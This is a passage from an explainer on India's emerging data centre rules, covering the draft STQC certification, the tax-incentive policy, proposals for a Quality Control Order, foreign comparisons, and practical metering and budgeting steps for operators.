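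Indian officials also seem to doubt that voluntary guidance is enough. CERT-In says in its guidelines that ethical principles alone cannot govern AI, and Vaishnaw now wants a law. Neither has published figures on how many companies follow the existing guidance, so their view is a judgement about the risks.

Suppliers of hiring or lending software get much less public attention than the developers in these studies, so a general promise to follow a standard will probably affect them less. Their customers can make the promise more specific. The bank in the example could require its supplier to report approval rates for men and women by income band every quarter, and to explain in writing any ratio below 0.8.

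## How to prepare for compulsory data centre rules

India approves data centres under general building and environmental rules, and the BIS standards for measuring their efficiency are voluntary. Both may change. The IT ministry (MeitY) has drafted a certification scheme and announced a national policy, and some commentators want a Quality Control Order (QCO) to make the BIS standards compulsory. None of these has a final text. For now, an operator should pay only for what any version of the rules would require: meters, a year of reliable data and a record of the certificates it already holds.

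### Why the rules may tighten

India's installed data centre capacity grew from 375 MW in 2020 to about 1,575 MW in August 2026, according to a reply to Parliament reported by Indian Infrastructure. PSU Watch's *Electricity demand from data centres to reach 13.56 GW by 2031-32* reports that in March 2026 the government expected data centres to need 13.56 GW of power by 2031–32. By August the forecast had risen by a quarter to about 17 GW, nearly eleven times the present capacity.

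These forecasts could be badly wrong, but an earlier one was too low. *Recommendations on Regulatory Framework for Promoting Data Economy* (2022), from the telecom regulator TRAI, quoted an estimate that data centre capacity would reach 1,078 MW by 2025. It actually reached around 1,500 MW.

Individual sites are also getting bigger. Projects above 50 MW make up 55% of planned capacity in the main markets, according to IANS's *India's data centre pipeline shifts towards larger facilities* (2026). At full load, a 50 MW site would use as much electricity in a year as eight of the invented Chennai data centres from the earlier examples.

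Data centres still account for less than 1% of India's installed power capacity, so the strain is mostly local. Residents near Amazon's site outside Mumbai have protested about power, water and noise, according to Business Standard's *Govt to roll out data centre policy* (2026). In Visakhapatnam, environmentalists say Google's $15 billion project threatens wildlife and improperly uses temple land. Both companies deny wrongdoing and say their technology keeps resource use low. Residents could check the claim about resource use if power and water figures were published, but those figures wouldn't resolve the disputes over noise and temple land.

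The government also wants investment in data centres, which it sees as a $200 billion opportunity. Business Standard reports that the finance minister has announced a tax break until 2047 for companies that set up data centres. The government therefore seems more likely to start by attaching conditions to incentives than by imposing fines.

Large sites already have some binding duties. A data centre needs environmental clearance if it is part of a building project with more than 20,000 square metres of built-up area, or of a large township project, according to Business Standard's *AI data centres don't need standalone environmental clearance, says govt* (2026). The reviewing authority considers the site's fresh water supply, water balance and wastewater reuse. State pollution boards also enforce the water and air laws. Because the clearance depends on area, a compact AI site might not need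 it even if it uses more electricity than a much larger, older building.

States may tighten their rules before the central government does. On 14 October 2026 NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, released a framework for states to check the supply of electricity, water and land before they approve a project (Hindustan Times' *States asked to assess resources before clearing data centres* (2026)). Under the framework, states would also weigh the economic benefits that developers promise (Outlook India's *Why NITI Aayog Wants States to Check Power, Water* (2026)). The framework is guidance, although MeitY and the power ministry contributed to it (IANS's *NITI Aayog unveils data‑centre evaluation framework to guide states on sustainable growth* (2026)). Karnataka has gone further with a policy for 2026–2031 that combines expansion with tighter checks on power and water (Kava and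 Karunakaran, *Karnataka's new data centre policy puts water, energy in focus*).

### The national policy

MeitY released a draft, *Data Centre Policy 2020* (2020), for discussion in November 2020. It proposed giving data centres infrastructure status and promised a detailed incentive scheme later. In February 2022, the operator STT Global (2022) still expected the government to roll out the policy. More than four years later, India has no dedicated data centre policy.

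A newer, more specific draft from 2025 would exempt developers from tax for up to 20 years if they met targets for new capacity, jobs and power usage effectiveness (PUE), according to Aryan in *Govt proposes tax exemption of up to 20 years*. MeitY would also ask the finance ministry for tax credits on construction and cooling equipment. Missing the PUE target would not be illegal, but a developer could lose a great deal of money if it lost the exemption.

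Aryan does not give the target, so suppose it were a PUE of 1.3. The Chennai site with dry cooling towers uses 53,000 MWh in total, 40,000 MWh of it for IT, so its PUE is 1.325. To reach 1.3, it would have to save 1,000 MWh by raising its cooling efficiency ratio (CER) from 4.0 to about 4.4.

A data centre might meet a PUE target without saving any energy. If 800 MWh is lost in the cables between the UPS and the servers, a meter at the UPS would count that loss as IT energy. It would show 40,800 MWh instead of the 40,000 MWh that reaches the servers, and the PUE would be 1.30. A policy that sets a target therefore has to specify where the operator meters IT energy, and an operator should read that clause before spending money on chillers.

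On 14 October 2026 Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, said India was rolling out a data centre policy. He wanted to stop data centres from pushing up other consumers' electricity bills, but did not say what the policy would cover or when it would appear. News coverage up to early December shows no published text. *Problem isn't Data Centres; It's Lack of Clear, Specific Rules* (Bordoloi, 2026) appeared on the website of Sify, a data centre operator, as late as 1 December.

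### Where the certification scheme came from

The certification scheme goes back to TRAI's recommendations of November 2022. TRAI found that India had no minimum design requirements for data centres. The National Building Code treated them as commercial offices, so they had to provide parking for more staff than they would ever have. TRAI proposed three kinds of certification, each to be handled by a different body.

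| Certification | Who should develop it | Link to incentives |
|---|---|---|
| General, based on Indian Standards | BIS | None proposed |
| Security, based on third-party audits | The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC) and STQC, MeitY's testing directorate | Not before the scheme is in place |
| Green data centres | The Indian Green Building Council and TEC | States could tie subsidies to it later |

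TRAI suggested that operators follow an international standard such as EN 50600, a European series on data centre buildings, power, cooling and security, until BIS had its own scheme. BIS has since adopted several parts of ISO/IEC 22237, which covers much the same topics. It has not produced the building norms for Indian conditions that TRAI wanted, with rules on ceiling heights, earthquakes, diesel storage and compulsory rainwater harvesting.

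Most of the companies and associations that commented on certification in 2022 supported it, and most were willing to have incentives linked to it. Many had existing schemes in mind, such as the American TIA-942 standard or the Uptime Institute's tiers, which grade a site by how well it can keep running when equipment fails. Only a few opposed any compulsory Indian certificate. The later dispute is therefore more about whose certificate should count than about whether to certify data centres.

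### What the draft covers and where it stands

STQC had a draft by the summer of 2025, and Nasscom, the trade body of India's technology industry, posted preliminary feedback on it on 12 July. The draft covers land use, power consumption and security, according to KNN India's *India Moves Ahead with Data Centre Certification Despite Industry Concerns* (2025), and is meant to set standards for how data centres are run and maintained. That is much broader than the security scheme TRAI had proposed for STQC. Press accounts give no thresholds, fees or deadlines, so an operator can't yet tell whether it would pass.

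It was also unclear whether certification would be compulsory, or how the scheme would treat small operators and existing foreign certificates, according to Outlook Business' *Government to Press Ahead with India-Specific Data-Centre Certification Despite Industry Pushback*.

In December 2025 the government was considering changes to suit AI facilities, according to *India to Update Data Centre Policies for AI Consumption* (Bhushan, 2025). Telecom Live's *Data centre certification push to be tailored to make it AI ready* repeats industry estimates that these facilities need five times the power and ten times the water of ordinary data centres, and floors that can carry 20 times the weight per unit area.

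These estimates would make a poor basis for a rule. Companies told TRAI in 2022 that an ordinary data centre floor should carry more than 1,500 kg per square metre. Twenty times that load, as estimated, would be 30 tonnes per square metre, roughly the weight of a loaded lorry. The water estimate is also doubtful. Using ten times the water for five times the power would double the water used per kWh, but the government told Parliament in August 2026 that the new cooling systems and denser racks reduce water use. AI sites need stronger floors and more power, but STQC should base its numbers on equipment specifications and metered sites.

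The revision is the latest reported step, and the scheme does not appear to be in force.

### The argument over certification

Officials argue that one national norm would replace differing state rules. Operators told Outlook Business that a building that "should take a year" often takes three or more in India, partly because states have different building, power and approval requirements. TRAI said a new data centre needs close to 30 permissions.

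A national certificate would help only if states accepted it in place of some of their own checks; otherwise it would be one more approval to obtain. STQC can certify that a site has two independent power feeds, but it can't make a state electricity company supply the second one. To avoid duplicate checks, the government could publish, with the scheme, a list of the state approvals that a certificate replaces.

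The government also cites security and power use. A breach or long outage at one site can affect many banks, hospitals and ministries at once, and their customers cannot inspect the building. Officials say certification would make data centres more reliable and efficient and strengthen oversight.

Nasscom replied that much of this checking already happens. Operators hold international certificates, and STQC audits the cloud providers that MeitY approves for government work. Nasscom asked what a further certificate would add for them. It also argued that other countries may have local rules for particular risks but rarely create broad certification schemes that go beyond international norms. However, TRAI's document lists Germany and Mexico as having their own data centre standards and tier certificates, which is some evidence against this claim.

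Officials say the draft tries to balance international practice with India's energy, land and security conditions, and that the agencies involved are coordinating to avoid overlapping demands. This is fair in principle. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, for example, shows that a company manages information security systematically, but not that its diesel tanks are above the flood line. Only a clause-by-clause comparison with existing standards can show how much of the scheme is new, and STQC could settle much of the dispute by publishing one.

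Nasscom's objection that the draft treats all data centres alike is harder to answer. The draft does not distinguish between an enterprise site that serves one company, a co-location site that rents space to many, and a hyperscale site built for a huge cloud business. A bank with a small server room and a second site in another city may not need the backup equipment that a co-location company needs. The government has in effect accepted that sites differ, since it is planning changes for AI facilities. However, industry participants in the consultations pointed out that the largest operators already have their own design frameworks, so a common standard would mainly help everyone else.

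An operator with foreign customers would still need the certificates those customers recognise and would have to pay for the Indian one as well. Industry groups say this could discourage investment, but the press accounts contain no estimate of the extra cost, so it is hard to know whether it would be a serious obstacle or negligible compared with the price of a data centre.

Nasscom wants a voluntary scheme with tiers based on risk, in which an operator that already meets MeitY's and global standards only has to prove that it meets any requirements those standards don't cover. It also asked for a broad choice of standards in its response to the 2020 policy, according to *nasscom urges government to not restrict data centre fiscal incentives*. The tiers are a good idea because they would give the government most of what it wants at a lower cost. Making the scheme voluntary is a weaker idea,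 because careless operators are the least likely to apply.

A voluntary certification scheme may become compulsory in practice for some companies, because the government buys or subsidises a lot of computing. Under its AI programme, for example, 14 approved providers and data centres offer start-ups and researchers about 38,231 graphics processors at a subsidised price. If the government required an STQC certificate from such suppliers, any company that wanted this business would have to get one.

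### Calls for a Quality Control Order

Supporters of a quality control order (QCO) on the February standards argue in the trade press that voluntary standards are a useful nudge, but that the government will eventually have to make improved versions compulsory. They also want site inspections, frequent reviews and trained auditors. They have a point about inspections, because most of the errors an operator can make in measuring its cooling efficiency ratio (CER) overstate its efficiency.

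Reviewing the standards every six months, as some propose, could change the method halfway through a measurement, because a CER covers 12 months. It would be more workable to review any limit annually and leave the method unchanged for several years.

The main objection is the cost to small firms. Under the assumptions in the cost estimate below, preparing to report costs a small data centre about 9% of its yearly electricity bill and the Chennai site about 1%. Start-ups that rent cloud services would bear some of this cost through higher prices. Supporters could propose a size threshold, or later dates for small companies like those in the appliances order of April 2026. A threshold seems better, because a server room with little cooling can't save much electricity, however long it has to comply.

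The other gap is cybersecurity, which a QCO on the CER or on cloud concepts would not improve. Supporters of a QCO want security requirements added to it, but the STQC scheme looks like a better place for them because TRAI designed its security certification around outside audits. TRAI also recommended that data centres buy security-sensitive equipment only from sources the government trusts, as telecom companies must. The audits could follow the telecom licence, under which a certified agency checks the network every year. Operators should prepare for these audits separately from their energy reporting.

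### How reporting became a duty elsewhere

The European Union started with measurement. Its Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data centres with an IT power demand of at least 500 kW to report to a European database. The first reports were due by 15 September 2024, and later ones are due by 15 May each year. The EU uses the reports to calculate PUE, water usage effectiveness, the energy reuse factor and the renewable energy factor. The scheme originally set no minimum for any of these four ratios. India has adopted standards for all of them.

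Germany added limits in its Energy Efficiency Act of November 2023. As passed, the act requires data centres that open from July 2026 to reach a PUE of 1.2 within two years and to reuse some of their waste heat. Older sites must reach 1.5 by July 2027 and 1.3 by July 2030. Sites below 300 kW are exempt. Later amendments may have changed these dates.

Singapore stopped approving new data centres. TRAI thought this had pushed greener projects towards the rest of the region, especially India. In 2022 Singapore reopened applications through a pilot scheme, but only for designs with a PUE of 1.3 or lower.

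An Indian PUE limit should vary with climate and come with a limit on water use. If India copied the German limit of 1.2, the Chennai site would have to cut its total electricity use from 53,000 to 48,000 MWh. If all of the saving came from cooling, its CER would have to rise from 4.0 to 7.8. The operator in the earlier example achieved roughly this by switching to evaporative towers, which used 60 million litres of water a year. A German limit in Chennai could therefore save electricity but make the water problem worse, and residents in India are already protesting about both.

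The EU's approach of requiring reporting before setting limits would suit India better. The government has little reliable data on Indian data centres, and a year or two of compulsory reporting from those above a certain size would show which limits are realistic.

### What to do now

The following steps are worth taking whether the final rule is a certificate, a tax condition, a QCO or nothing at all.

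1. **Install the meters.** Measure electricity where it enters the site, at the UPS output and at the IT equipment, with separate meters for chillers, pumps, fans and towers. Add heat meters on the chilled-water pipes and a water meter on every supply, including tankers and boreholes. With IT energy metered at two points, the operator can calculate the PUE whichever one the rule chooses.
2. **Collect a full year of data.** An operator that starts on 1 January 2027 will have its first annual figures at the end of that year. One that waits for a final rule in, say, October 2027 will have none before October 2028.
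3. **Keep the raw readings.** Annual ratios can't be recalculated if the rule draws the boundary differently, but hourly readings can. With 37 meters, that is about 324,000 readings a year, which fit on any laptop. Note every meter replacement and gap.
4. **Map existing certificates to Indian numbers.** List the standard, edition, scope, expiry date and auditor of each certificate, and find the closest Indian Standard.
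5. **Name one person to follow the drafts.** MeitY, STQC, BIS and the state government could each publish something. When a consultation opens, that person should send in the site's own figures, which will be more persuasive than a general complaint about cost.

The fourth step might begin like this:

| What the operator has | Closest Indian document | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| EN 50600 certificate for the building, power, cooling or security systems | IS/ISO/IEC 22237, matching part | The numbering and editions differ between the two series |
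| PUE or CER report under ISO/IEC 30134 | IS/ISO/IEC 30134, same part | Whether the years match |
| TIA-942 rating or Uptime tier | No identical Indian text | Clause by clause against 22237 |
| STQC audit for MeitY's cloud approval | None; keep the audit report | Which sites and services the audit covered |

This table is for internal use, not for advertising.

This rough budget covers the Chennai site and a small data centre that uses 1,600 MWh a year, including 1,000 MWh for IT. The small data centre cools its rooms with air units and has no chilled water. All prices are assumptions until quotations replace them. One lakh is 100,000 rupees.

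| Item (lakh rupees) | Chennai site | Small site |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity meters at 0.4 each, installed | 12.0 (30 meters) | 3.2 (8 meters) |
| Heat meters at 3 each | 12.0 (4 meters) | 0 |
| Water meters at 0.5 each | 1.5 (3 meters) | 0 |
| Data logging and set-up | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Staff time in the first year | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Outside check of the first year's figures | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Mapping certificates | 2.0 | 1.0 |
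| **Total** | **47.5** | **11.7** |
| Yearly electricity bill at 8 rupees per kWh | 4,240 | 128 |
| Total as a share of the bill | 1.1% | 9.1% |

The Chennai operator would recover its money by saving 594 MWh, about 6% of one year's cooling electricity. That is plausible, but not guaranteed, if the meters show a pump running at full speed unnecessarily. The small operator would have to save 146 MWh, nearly a tenth of the electricity it uses in a year. It might sensibly start with three or four electricity meters and a spreadsheet, and skip the outside check. Its average IT load is only 114 kW, so thresholds like the European or German ones would exempt it.

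### What can wait

Operators should not buy a certificate just because they expect STQC to accept it, since the scheme's list of accepted certificates is not public. They can also put off hiring auditors for the Indian scheme, replacing chillers to meet a guessed PUE limit, and strengthening floors for AI racks they have no plans to install. Any of these may be worth doing for a customer or to save money, but operators should judge them on those grounds.

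In a new building, some choices are expensive to reverse, so the designer should leave straight lengths of pipe where heat meters can go, put cooling and offices on separate circuits, and allow space for a second power feed and for treated wastewater. A developer hoping to claim the proposed tax exemption should ask its tax adviser whether a site that opens before the policy takes effect would qualify.
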